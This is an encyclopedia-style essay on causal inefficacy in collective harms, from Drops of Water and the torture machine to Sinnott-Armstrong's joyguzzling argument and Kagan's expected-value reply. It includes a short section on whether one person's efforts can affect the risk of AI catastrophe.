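# Causal inefficacy: whether one person's act matters to collective harms, from climate and consumer ethics to the prevention of AI catastrophe

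## Why a single act seems to make no difference to a collective harm

In ethics, causal inefficacy is the apparent inability of one person's act to change a harm that many people cause together. Drivers, air passengers and beef eaters together warm the climate, yet it is hard to believe that any flood will be shallower because one commuter took the bus. Some philosophers conclude that the commuter has no duty to leave her car at home. Others answer that her choice can affect the climate after all, or that she has reason to take the bus whatever the effects. People raise the same doubt about voting, buying meat or cheap clothes, giving to charity, and taking a job in an industry one wishes did not exist.

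Much of the modern debate goes back to Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later printed in Polish in the journal *Etyka* as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. Glover opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he does not. This argument would excuse almost anything, since someone else is always willing to work even as a hired killer or torturer. The third chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", takes up the subject with examples that philosophers still argue over.

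### The inefficacy argument

The best known of those examples is Drops of Water, a variant of one of Glover's. In the version in Nefsky (2023), *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, ten thousand men in a desert suffer from intensely painful thirst. (Parfit's version has a thousand.) Ten thousand people near the desert each have a pint of water. They cannot go in themselves, but they can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men and be shared equally among them. If most people pour, the men get relief. But one pint shared among ten thousand men gives each about a twentieth of a millilitre, or a single drop, which seems too little to change how anyone's thirst feels. So each person with a pint can ask what point there is in giving it up.

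Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Together we cause, or fail to prevent, a serious harm, which we would avoid or reduce if enough of us acted otherwise.
2. The harm would be the same without my act.
3. The effects of an act give a reason for or against it only if the act makes a difference, which means that the outcome would have been better or worse without it.
4. So the effects of my act give me no reason for or against it.

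In Drops of Water, "my act" is keeping the pint. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 makes it uncomfortable, because everyone in the group can reason in the same way. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, infers that if each person acts on the reasons she has, each will presumably perform the act, and the bad outcome will come about. The conclusion concerns only effects, so someone who accepts it can still think that fairness or a promise obliges her to pour.

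The inefficacy argument requires that one act leave the harm unchanged. People often reach it from a weaker thought, that one act makes only a small difference given the size of the problem. Glover rightly treats this thought separately. World hunger will continue whatever one donor gives, but a person whom the donation keeps alive gains just as much if a million others are hungry as if none are. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, lists this appeal to the size of the problem among several faulty routes to "no difference". Another is the thought that climate change will happen anyway, so one's own emissions cannot matter. But the climate can change by more or less, and emissions may affect how much.

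### Three structures that look alike

In Drops of Water, each contribution is too small to notice. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives a similar example, adapted from Parfit, of a torture machine with a thousand switches and a different person at each. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to detect, so he cannot tell 778 switches from 777, but all thousand together leave him in terrible pain. Kagan calls the current the underlying dimension, which is the quantity that each act adds to and that determines how much harm there is. Each switch changes the current but does not seem to change the pain. In Drops of Water, the underlying dimension is the amount of water in the cart, and the harm is thirst. In climate change, the underlying dimension is the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, and the harm is the resulting damage.

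It is hard to say whether a pure case of this sort is coherent. Parfit supposes that a hundred of his thousand altruists have already poured their pints into the cart, and that beyond this point no man could notice an extra thousandth of a pint. If a pain cannot get better or worse unless the sufferer could notice, then each man's pain is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. It follows that a man who drinks a whole pint suffers at least as badly as if he had drunk a tenth of one, which is absurd. Parfit avoids this conclusion by allowing that pain can ease by an amount too small to notice. Kagan finds imperceptible differences in pain very hard to believe in.

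Glover had illustrated the same difficulty with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's meal. A week later they want to do it again but have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. The bowls end up empty, but because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, the bandits conclude that none of them has harmed anyone. Glover proposes a "principle of divisibility" in reply: where harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred acts like mine make a noticeable difference, I have caused a hundredth of that harm.

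Other contributions matter only at a threshold. Kagan imagines a village that lives off a small lake. The fish can replace their numbers as long as the villagers do not take too many, so up to some unknown point, catching one more fish changes nothing. Then somebody takes one too many and the stock collapses. In a triggering case like this, most acts have no effect on the harm and a few have a very large one. Elections work this way too, because the result is all or nothing. A candidate whose only opponent has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. Kagan thinks buying a supermarket chicken is also a triggering case. Premise 2 is then true of nearly everyone, but hardly anyone can know that it is true of them.

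These two structures are easy to confuse because in both, an individual's own contribution looks negligible to them. Kagan suspects that many cases described as having imperceptible effects are really triggering cases, and that many real-world cases are mixtures. For instance, a gas that harms nobody below a certain dose would have a trigger even though each factory's share of it is minute.

Glover's weapons scientist is a different case because he may do much of the work on a terrible weapon. His act makes no difference only because another chemist would have done the same work in his place. Philosophers usually discuss this through Bernard Williams's example of George, who needs a job, dislikes chemical warfare, and learns that if he turns down a research post, someone else will take it. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and argues that it would remain a problem even if philosophers solved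 the puzzle about drops. He finds it throughout competitive markets. For example, a clothing manufacturer who treats workers better loses the orders to a harsher rival, and the workers are no better off.

Nefsky would exclude George's case from the discussion because her problem concerns open cases, in which the outcome still depends on what people do. In a closed case the outcome is already settled. She illustrates this with a version of Drops of Water in which a perfectly reliable machine will top up the cart however many people pour, so the men will get all the water they need. Any reason to add a pint would then have to be something other than relieving thirst. George's case is closed only by stipulation, and Nefsky takes it to raise the separate question of why one should avoid being a cause of something bad that will happen regardless. But few people who turn down a job know that an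 equally able replacement is waiting, and as Glover points out, a refusal on principle can also have some influence on colleagues.

### Actual and expected difference, marginal and average effect

Premise 3 speaks of making a difference, and there are two ways to take that. Venkatesh mentions a gun with only one of its chambers loaded. Suppose that it has six, and that someone points it at a stranger, pulls the trigger and hits an empty chamber. The actual difference to the stranger's safety is nil. Yet the possible effects were an excellent reason not to pull the trigger. Expected value captures this. It is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

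expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × value of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × value of outcome 2) + …

The gun has a one-in-six chance of causing a death and a five-in-six chance of doing nothing, so the expected loss is one sixth of a life. The expected difference an act makes is its expected value minus that of the alternative.

If reasons depend on expected difference, the inefficacy argument needs a stronger second premise than that the harm would in fact be the same without my act. Either there must be no appreciable chance that the harm would be different, or the chances of doing good and of doing harm must cancel out. The stronger premise may well be false for a fisherman who takes one fish too many, since he might trigger the collapse. In a pure case of imperceptible contributions, as Kagan describes it, there is no chance of a difference that matters, so there is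 no expected difference. The same is true for George if his replacement is certain to turn up and do equivalent work.

A second distinction is between the marginal effect, which is what one more act changes, and the average effect, which is the total effect of all such acts divided by their number. The two differ in a pair of examples from Parfit. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Five people go. On average each of them saves twenty lives, but the fifth adds nothing, because the other four would have been enough. If she could have saved ten people somewhere else, she should have gone there, even though ten is fewer than her "share" of twenty. Now suppose there are only four possible rescuers. The average effect is twenty-five lives, but all hundred miners die if any one rescuer stays away, so the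 marginal effect of each is a hundred. If one of them leaves to save fifty people elsewhere, because fifty is more than twenty-five, fifty more people die overall.

The inefficacy argument is about marginal effects. If a million purchases together cause great suffering, we can calculate the average suffering per purchase, but that average alone does not show what would have happened with one purchase fewer. It is sometimes still the best available estimate, because a person who has no idea how close the next threshold is may have little else to go on. Much of the later dispute is about when she is justified in relying on it.

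### Instrumental and non-instrumental replies

Nefsky divides the answers to the argument into two families. Instrumental replies are those on which the act can influence the outcome. They usually dispute premise 2, by showing that one more pint or one less car journey does make a difference, or at least might. Nefsky instead disputes premise 3, proposing that an act can make real progress towards an outcome even if it does not by itself make the difference between one outcome and another.

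Non-instrumental replies leave the argument unchallenged and look for a reason that doesn't depend on the act's effects. Pouring the water might express concern for the thirsty men, be one's fair share of a common task, or make one a member of the group that rescues them. For harms, the reason is often that joining in makes a person complicit, meaning morally involved in a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together. Such reasons can hold even in a closed case, where there is nothing left to influence.

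Parfit's own answer is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This view is hard to classify because it appeals to effects, but they are the effects of the whole set, and no individual decides what that set will be.

### The same doubt about AI

Someone who worries about artificial intelligence can apply the inefficacy argument to her own acts almost unchanged. She most fears an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, caused by AI systems or their use. This definition is close to the concepts that Greaves (2023) surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, which names advanced AI among the sources of such risks. Greaves begins with extinction, which she says must be premature, since humanity will die out eventually anyway. She then widens the concept to events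 about as bad, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. She also notes that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if intelligent, sentient successors go on to live well. A wave of AI-assisted fraud or a severe recession would not count as an AI catastrophe unless it led to something irreversible.

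Suppose this person is a software engineer. She could take a job in AI safety research, give part of her salary to a group that campaigns for regulation, sign an open letter, or refuse a post at a company that builds the most powerful systems. Thousands of other people and several companies and governments will determine how AI turns out, so she finds it hard to believe that her signature would determine whether a catastrophe happens.

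Her options raise different difficulties. Adding one name to a letter with thirty thousand others seems too small to matter, like a drop of water, though it could be more like a vote if politicians respond only above a certain number. A donation may change nothing unless it is the one that lets an organisation hire somebody. Refusing the company's post puts her in George's position, because the next candidate might do the work about as well. Accepting the safety job raises the same problem, except that the work does good instead of harm.

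The underlying dimension is also harder to identify for AI catastrophe than for climate change. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the same stock of gas, whoever emits it. Research papers, donations, signatures and refusals add to different things, and it is uncertain how strongly any of these affects whether a catastrophe occurs.

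## The sceptical view: no individual duty to cut one's own emissions

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagines taking a fuel-hungry sport utility vehicle out on a fine Sunday afternoon just for pleasure. Unlike a commuter, he has nowhere he needs to go. He isn't driving to relieve depression, and he could have had a hybrid but likes the feeling of power. He concludes that he has no moral obligation not to go. If even this drive breaks no obligation, hardly any ordinary emission does.

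Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that people are warming the planet by burning fossil fuels, and he holds that governments, especially that of the United States, must do something about it. He asks what a driver is obliged to do when they don't. Two examples suggest that a government's duty sometimes passes to individuals and sometimes does not. If the government lets a bridge fall into disrepair, a citizen does not acquire a duty to mend it, or even to fill one crack, though the bridge would be sound if everybody filled one. But if the government stops running schools, parents plausibly do have to teach their own children to read. We therefore need a way to tell which kind of case the Sunday drive is.

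He looks for a moral principle that would condemn the drive. He admits that it seems wrong to him too, but he thinks that if it is wrong, some defensible principle should explain why. He takes the candidates in turn and argues that each one either fails to cover the drive or is false.

### Does the drive cause harm?

The most natural candidate is the harm principle, which obliges us not to cause harm to others. The drive would plainly break this principle if one person had to breathe all the exhaust. But the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm from climate change. The planet will warm even if he stays at home, and his exhaust would hurt no one if nobody else emitted anything.

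Sinnott-Armstrong allows that an act can be a cause of harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough. If a sixth man joins in, his push is neither necessary nor sufficient for the death, but Sinnott-Armstrong counts it as a cause because the man intends harm and his act is unusual. Similarly, a match needs both friction and oxygen to light, but we call the friction the cause because oxygen is nearly always there. The Sunday driver intends no harm, and Sunday drives are common, so there is no reason to single out his drive from all the other conditions that contribute to a warmer climate.

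This is a strange account of causation. A man who helped push the car for the exercise, knowing what would happen, would be as much a cause of the death as his companions. His intention affects how much we blame him, but it is hard to see how it could make his push a cause if it wasn't one already.

*It's Not My Fault* also compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood after torrential rain. Pouring in cyanide would be different, since someone downstream might drink a few molecules of it and die. Greenhouse gases are not poisons, and in small quantities they do no harm. *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, likens burning a gallon of fuel to adding one drop to a flood a metre deep and 18.2 square kilometres in area.

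Keeping back one's pint in Drops of Water may do imperceptible harm, and someone might say the same of the drive. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that such harms exist. If he fills his squirt gun by taking a drop of water from each of a thousand men dying of thirst, he harms them, though none of them will notice. The difference from the drive is presumably that each of those men loses some water. The drive may warm the planet infinitesimally, but warming hurts people only through storms, floods, droughts and heat waves, and he says that nobody can trace any of these to his driving.

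### The other principles

One objection to the sceptical view is that each driver is responsible for a share of the great harm that all emissions do together. The 2005 essay does not discuss this objection, but Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong reply to it in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018). ("Joyguzzling" is their name for the Sunday drive.) They argue that something can be part of a cause without causing any part of the effect. The lecture notes give the example of a collection of neurons that produces a mental image of an elephant, though no single neuron produces a piece of the elephant. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong think the marginal effect of one more drive is what matters morally. They are right that dividing the total proves nothing by itself, as the case of Parfit's fifth rescuer shows.

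The risk principle looks more promising. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong, because he put other people in danger. Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that the Sunday drive adds to anyone's danger, just as plucking one hair seems to have no chance of making a man bald. He adds that a ban on increasing risk would forbid almost everything, since even sober driving is slightly dangerous. But this second reply works only against a crude version of the principle. We could say instead that it is wrong to impose even a small risk on others when we could avoid it with little sacrifice, as we could by giving up a Sunday drive for fun.

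The drive could also do harm indirectly, if neighbours copied it or it became a habit. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that this would make the drive wrong only for people who are unusually popular or prone to addiction, and that the extra emissions would be too small to matter anyway. By the lecture notes' estimate, a one-gallon drive every week for fifty years would add a little over half a cup of water to the same flood. This supports his argument only if half a cup is harmless, which his critics dispute.

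According to the group principle, it is wrong to perform an act that makes one part of a group whose actions together cause harm. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that this assumes what it should prove, and he offers counterexamples. In one, people in a crowded airport are all talking so loudly that some passengers cannot hear the announcements and miss their flights. One more person does no wrong by talking too, because those passengers would miss their flights anyway. Nor would it be wrong to cash a $600 cheque that the government has sent to everybody, even if the total cost will force it to slash programmes for the poor, since leaving one cheque uncashed would not save the programmes. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong add a case in which twenty-three senators stabbed Caesar and no single stab was enough to kill him. Each senator is responsible for the death, they say, but only because the senators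 conspired and each meant to kill him, whereas drivers have not conspired to warm the planet.

He rejects the universalization principle, which forbids any act that would be disastrous if everyone did it. He argues that although it would be disastrous if nobody had children, any one person may choose not to have them. He also rejects the principle that we must not act in ways that express a vice, asking what vice there is in harmless fun. This reply, like several of the others, depends on the claim that the drive does no harm.

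### What the sceptic allows

This supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's title suggests. Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it is morally better not to waste fuel, that we should praise people who don't, and that we might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving in general. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly say that refraining may well be "optimal or virtuous" (quoted in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018), and they limit their thesis to "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas. They deny that refraining is morally required, so a critic could not rightly accuse the Sunday driver of violating a moral requirement. Sinnott-Armstrong does believe that individuals have an obligation to press their governments to act, and he thinks they cannot discharge it by living simply.

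He concedes, awkwardly for his view, that people who regularly drive for fun should perhaps feel guilty and ashamed. A lecture outline of *It's Not My Fault* raises the question of whether this makes sense if they have violated no obligation. People might regret having done less than the best, but guilt usually implies having done something wrong.

### Harms that emerge only at a large scale

In response to the 2005 essay, the philosopher Avram Hiller asked what causes climate change if individual drives do not. If the cause is everyone's driving taken together, that would have to be some odd entity over and above the separate drives. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that climate change may be emergent, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, as a pool of oil is slimy although no single molecule of it is. In the same way, they suggest, single molecules of greenhouse gas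 do not cause parts of dangerous climate impacts, although enough molecules together cause the whole. Arrangement matters as well as number, because the same gas would not change the climate if it were spread in a sheet one molecule thick far from the Earth's surface. They claim only that their opponents have not ruled out emergence, not that they have proved it themselves.

This is unconvincing as an account of warming. Each molecule of carbon dioxide can absorb heat radiation and send some of it back towards the ground without the others. Moving the molecules further away changes how much they warm the planet, but warming still does not depend on molecules interacting, as sliminess does.

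The idea is more plausible for the harms that warming causes. A sea wall may hold until the water reaches a certain level and then fail, and the damage is not a sum of small damages from each tonne of gas. But in that case climate harm has thresholds, and the sceptic has to show that one drive has no chance of crossing any of them. The sceptic gains little by arguing, as with the plucked hair, that no single addition makes the change. There may be no hair whose loss makes a man bald, because "bald" is a vague word. Whether a wall gives way is a physical matter, and its breaking point need not be vague, however hard it is to find.

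### Replies that accept the drive may do no harm

In *Don't Join the Joyride*, Skjerve and Lavik (2019) think that if the drive does a tiny harm, an obligation not to take it follows quite easily, just as it would be wrong to pinch a stranger's finger for no reason even though the pain lasts only a second. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a rule against such tiny harms would forbid cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik reasonably answer that we must weigh harms against benefits. Hot meals matter a good deal, while someone who gives up a joyride can go for a walk or drive an electric car instead. They also deny that climate change is a closed case, since nobody knows that it is too late for either the climate or climate politics.

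For the sake of argument, though, Skjerve and Lavik accept a version of the sceptic's description, in which harm comes only when emissions pass a threshold and any one drive is extremely unlikely to push them past it. They then attack what they call the difference principle, which holds that an act matters morally only through the difference it makes to harms or benefits. In their example, two men ask a pharmacist for all her packages of Sudafed. She has good reason to think they are going from shop to shop collecting ingredients for methamphetamine, and that if she refuses they will go to the next one. She intends no harm, selling nasal spray is an ordinary thing to do, and her refusal would change nothing. Skjerve and Lavik think she should still refuse. They say the example also works with a customer who is collecting enough tranquillisers to kill himself.

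The sceptic can accept the verdict on the pharmacist and still defend the drive. The pharmacist would knowingly supply particular people with the means to commit a crime, whereas the driver supplies nobody. Skjerve and Lavik object in advance to features "manufactured" to separate the two cases, but this one has independent support because, as they note, Norwegian law might treat the pharmacist as an accomplice. The example is a serious problem for anyone who judges acts only by the difference they make. It does less to show that the driver has a duty, because he is not helping a wrongdoer.

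Their revised airport case, in which nobody is assisting a criminal, is harder to dismiss. An electric cart has crashed into a group of people, and the paramedics cannot communicate because so many passengers are talking loudly. It would be preposterous for a passenger to justify talking by saying that the others will not stop. The sceptic can still reply that one fewer voice might help a nearby paramedic, so the passenger cannot be confident that his silence would do no good. That is a fair answer, but it raises the question of how the driver can be so confident that cutting his emissions would do no good. Skjerve and Lavik go too far, however, when they infer that there is an obligation in every such case from the fact that there is one in some and no clear example without one. Their examples differ from the drive in too many other ways.

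They also distinguish two kinds of obligation. An autonomous obligation depends on an individual's reasons for acting, while a heteronomous obligation is a social norm, which we should enforce or not depending on what would happen if people in general followed it. A norm against joyguzzling could be worth having even if no single drive did harm, provided that disapproval changes how people behave. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong already allow that a near-universal social norm might create a moral requirement, though they say that no such norm exists yet. Skjerve and Lavik reply that such a norm won't appear unless somebody promotes it. This is true, but it gives the rest of us a reason to disapprove of the driver without giving him any reason to stay at home. One person's disapproval also contributes very little to a norm.

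A different reply to the sceptic rests on the drive being only for pleasure. It uses the principle that one is morally required to do something if there is a significant moral reason to do it and no sufficiently weighty moral reason against it. Sinnott-Armstrong grants that staying at home would be morally better, and it makes little sense to praise people for saving fuel unless they have some moral reason to save it. The only reason to drive is pleasure, which is not a moral reason. On this argument, staying at home is therefore required and not merely better, however the dispute about causation is settled. The sceptic can reasonably answer that some acts are good without being obligatory. Visiting a lonely stranger on a free afternoon is good, but few people think it would be wrong to read a novel instead. Anyone who accepts the principle must either explain why such visits are not obligatory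 or give up the idea that they are optional. The sceptic can also deny that the reason to save fuel is significant, but that returns him to the question of harm.

### From no detectable effect to no effect

The remaining replies deny that the drive is harmless, and some of them concern causation. Sinnott-Armstrong says that the drive is not necessary because the planet will warm anyway, but this test for causation gives the wrong answer in simple cases. Suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but she still broke it. The philosopher David Lewis, whose example this is, later proposed that one event influences another if how, when or whether the first occurs makes enough of a difference to how, when or whether the second occurs. A drive does slightly alter how the planet warms. It is unclear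 whether the alteration is "enough", because Lewis lets us ignore trivial influences, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. His account therefore leaves open whether the drive causes warming, so the sceptic cannot simply deny it. The sceptic can still argue that nobody is worse off if the drive only makes some flood arrive a fraction of a second earlier.

The more damaging charge is that he infers "no effect" from "no detectable effect". Nobody can trace a flood to his drive, but that reflects a limit on what we can find out. Philosophy Now's *Collective Action and Climate Change* illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose the chance of five droughts a year is 0.01 per cent if you stay at home and 0.010001 per cent if you drive. No scientist could detect the difference, but driving would still increase the risk.

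Sinnott-Armstrong answers that weather is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance can have large and unpredictable consequences, and a drive might as easily prevent a storm as cause one. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise stress the "fiendish complexity" of the pathways from emissions to extreme weather. But if a drive might prevent a storm, it can have an effect. The sceptic must then claim that its chances of doing harm and of doing good cancel out. He needs a separate argument for this, since he agrees that emissions as a whole make the climate more dangerous.

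## The expected-value view: a small chance of a large effect

If a Sunday drive might affect how much harm climate change does, the driver may have a reason not to take it, even though it will probably make no difference. Defenders of the expected-value view think the same reasoning applies to most collective harms. They agree with the sceptic that the effects of an act matter only if the act might make a difference. But they argue that even a very small chance of making one can be a strong reason if the difference would be very large.

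Kagan gives the fullest version of the argument in "Do I Make a Difference?", a defense of consequentialism, the theory that an act is right or wrong because of how its results compare with those of the alternatives. Critics usually object that consequentialists care about too few things besides results. Collective harms are more embarrassing for consequentialists, since the acts seem wrong because of their results, yet consequentialists seem unable to condemn any one of them. Richard Yetter Chappell adds in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that the mismatch between what the theory implies each person should do and what it implies the group should do needs explaining, rather than inefficacy itself. If we really cannot bring something about, a theory is right to imply that we shouldn't bother trying.

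A consequentialist could avoid this problem by judging groups as well as individuals, or by forbidding whatever would be bad if everyone did it. Kagan doesn't want to do either, because he thinks the results of a person's own act are enough to judge it by.

### One chance in T of affecting T chickens

Peter Singer had already used the core of the argument in "Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism" (1980), as had Alastair Norcross in "Puppies, Pigs, and People" (2004). Both reasoned that the meat industry must respond to falling demand at some point, so a person who gives up meat has a small chance of sparing a great many animals.

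Kagan works through the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't notice each sale, but he has to know roughly how many birds he has sold in order to restock. Whenever he has sold 25, he orders another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more. Now imagine a light over the counter that is green most of the time, turns yellow after the 24th sale and flashes red at the 25th. A customer who saw green would know that buying a chicken changed nothing. A customer who saw yellow would know that buying one meant suffering for 25 more birds. Real shops have no such light, so all she knows is that she has one chance in 25 of setting off an order:

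expected number of extra chickens = (1/25 × 25) + (24/25 × 0) = 1

Nothing depends on the number 25. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, the sum is

(1/T × T) + ((T − 1)/T × 0) = 1

A larger T makes a purchase less likely to matter, but it makes the effect larger in the same proportion if it does. The customer can know the expected effect without knowing T. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a diner gains from eating it instead of a vegetarian meal, so the purchase has negative expected value. The argument may also have some margin for error. Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020) that if one bird's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one would be wrong even if the expected effect were only about a hundredth of a bird.

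T drops out of the calculation because the butcher replaces what he sells. If he ordered much less, he would run out, and if he ordered much more, a growing number of unsold chickens would rot. In other collective problems, nobody matches the size of the effect to the number of acts that trigger it. A donor to a campaign for AI regulation may also have a small chance of tipping the result, but there is no known rate at which donations improve safety, so if she does not know where the thresholds are, she does not know the expected effect either.

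In the general version, n people act, and one of them triggers a total harm B. Their acts also do a total good g, or g/n each. If each person is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected harm of one act is B/n. If the acts together do more harm than good, B is greater than g, so B/n is greater than g/n and each act does more expected harm than good. If there are several triggers, each causes only part of the harm, but each person is more likely to be a trigger.

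B/n equals each person's equal share of the harm, but here it is an expected effect, so it depends on what the person knows. For example, Parfit's fifth rescuer has no expected effect if she knows that the other four are already on the platform.

### The size of the day's total

The story about the 25th customer is only a first approximation. Suppose that customers buy 67 chickens today. The 50th customer made the light flash red, but if she had walked past, the next customer would have bought the 50th chicken and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. None of the other customers made a difference either, because 66 sales lead to the same order as 67. But if the day's total is exactly 50, every customer made a difference, because with one fewer sale the butcher would have ordered one crate instead of two.

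Kagan concludes that the size of the whole day's cohort matters, not anyone's place in the queue. The total may be an exact multiple of 25 or exceed such a multiple by 1 to 24, and a customer with no special information must treat these 25 possibilities as equally likely. She therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a cohort in which 25 birds depend on her purchase, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

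The corrected account removes the mismatch in expected results that troubled consequentialists, but the mismatch in actual results remains. On the day with 50 sales, 25 birds would have been spared if any one customer had stayed away. Adding up that effect across all 50 customers gives 1,250 birds, although only 50 suffer. On the day with 67 sales, each purchase gave someone a meal and harmed no chicken, so judged by actual results nobody did anything wrong, yet together the purchases caused 50 birds to suffer.

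Chappell is untroubled by this. In *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) he accepts Kagan's reasoning and adds, drawing on Donald Regan's work on coordination, that the result can be bad even when everyone acts objectively rightly. He thinks this should lower our expectations of moral theories in general. That seems fair, but it makes the argument only as strong as the case for judging acts by expected results. Kagan assumes that standard without defending it, and he notes that most of the purchases he condemns in fact have good results overall.

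### What the buyer must not know

The argument depends on the buyer's ignorance. Kagan imagines a customer who has proof that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that other people will buy exactly 66 chickens today. If she buys one too, the total will be 67, which triggers no reorder. She knows that no bird will suffer because of her, so the expected harm is zero and her pleasure makes buying the better choice. Unless her purchase encourages others, a consequentialist cannot object. Kagan accepts this conclusion, which is reasonable enough for someone who cares only about results.

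The argument works even if the customer knows roughly how many chickens her butcher sells, as long as her uncertainty about the total is wide compared with the gap between thresholds. She may know that he sells between 150 and 250 a day and still have no idea whether today's total will be a multiple of 25. But if he changed his order only when daily sales passed 1,000, she would know that sales were nowhere near the threshold. Whether the uncertainty is wide enough in real markets is disputed. Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that, given what we know about buffers (slack in the supply chain, such as routine waste), the expected effect of a purchase is far below the average effect.

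Hedden agrees that evidence can defeat the argument. A voter can learn from polls roughly how far she is from the threshold, and in a lopsided election the chance that her vote will be decisive is tiny. He also observes that it would be a disaster if nobody produced food, yet no one thinks it wrong not to farm, because we know that plenty of people do. This example supports the expected-value view because it suggests that our judgements about collective harms already reflect what we know about thresholds.

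Hedden also gives a counterexample to the claim that expected value deals with every triggering case. In it, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip theirs, everybody goes to heaven for eternity, and if infinitely many do, everybody goes to hell. One more flip can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of making a difference. He does not think this should worry anyone much, because we have no settled judgement about such a case and real harms involve finite numbers of people.

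### The victim's answers

The expected-value argument doesn't help if an act has no chance of making a morally relevant difference. That seems to be true of the torture machine with a thousand switches, where the victim is in no pain when no switches are flipped and in agony when all are, but never feels the effect of a single flip. Any pleasure a torturer took in flipping his switch would then make the flip's expected value positive. Kagan responds that such a case is logically impossible.

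He has us imagine asking the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting. At 0 the victim answers no. Each setting is supposed to feel exactly like the one before it, so he must also answer no at 1, at 2, and so on up to 1,000, when he is in agony. But at 1,000 he would answer yes, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before it. A torturer who does not know which flips make that difference therefore has some chance of making the pain worse, and the machine is a triggering case after all.

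The change could be gradual. The victim might begin to hesitate, or he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred, up from ten at the previous setting. Such a small difference would be easy to miss. He might notice no difference when he compares settings 66 and 67 directly, yet find that 66 feels the same as 0 while 67 does not. Kagan uses these examples to explain why the case seemed possible. Our evidence that no flip matters comes from comparing neighbouring settings, and such comparisons can mislead us.

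Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had published a more careful version in 1997, in which the victim has unlimited time to try every setting as often as he likes and records his best description of each. This addresses the worry that a single answer might be a mistake, but it still relies on what he reports.

### Nefsky's reply from vagueness

Nefsky answered Kagan in "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011). According to Hedden, she accuses him of dismissing the sorites, the puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one, but enough grains plainly are a heap. Few people conclude that some particular grain must have made the difference. The reasoning about the machine looks very similar, so it is fair to ask why we should conclude that some particular switch made the difference.

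Kagan had anticipated the comparison with the sorites in a footnote. The sorites is about whether one grain can turn a non-heap into a heap, and a grain can make a pile look slightly bigger even if it can never make it a heap. But Kagan's argument uses the victim's answers to a vague question as evidence of how each setting feels. According to Hedden, Nefsky also objects that a person's reports need not match his feelings. Slight tissue damage might make the victim quicker to complain without making him feel any worse. Nefsky also objects that Kagan shows at most that two neighbouring settings feel different, when he needs one of them to feel worse.

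Hedden thinks a better argument doesn't rely on the victim's answers. If Ann is exactly as tall as Beth and Beth is exactly as tall as Carol, then Ann is exactly as tall as Carol. He claims this holds for every relation of the form "exactly as F as", whether F is tall, painful, fair or good. So if each setting of the machine were exactly as painful as the one before, setting 1,000 would be exactly as painful as setting 0. It isn't, so the pain must change between at least one setting and the next.

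Even if the victim cannot distinguish any setting from its neighbour, they may be able to distinguish settings that are further apart. Being indistinguishable shows that neighbouring settings are nearly as painful as each other, but not that they are exactly as painful. This also addresses the problem of vagueness without a solution to the sorites, which Hedden does not have. Perhaps no single switch turns "not in pain" into "in pain", but a switch can still change how much pain there is, and that matters morally too.

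This repair means accepting that the victim's pain can get worse without his being able to tell, which Kagan found very hard to believe. Hedden argues that a difference nobody could detect can still matter, using the example of an animal that has very little capacity to examine its own feelings and can tell two pains apart only when one is very slight and the other intense. Moderate pain is surely still worse for this animal than slight pain. I think this is right, and it makes the imperceptible differences in the torture machine much less mysterious.

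### Neither better, worse nor equal

Hedden points out a gap in his own argument. He has shown that some outcome in the series is not exactly as good as the one before, but it does not follow that the outcome is worse. Two things can fail to be equally good even though neither is better, a relation philosophers call parity. A job in philosophy and a job in journalism might be on a par. If they were equally good, an extra $100 a year for the philosopher would make philosophy the better job, but it seems that the two would still be on a par even with the raise.

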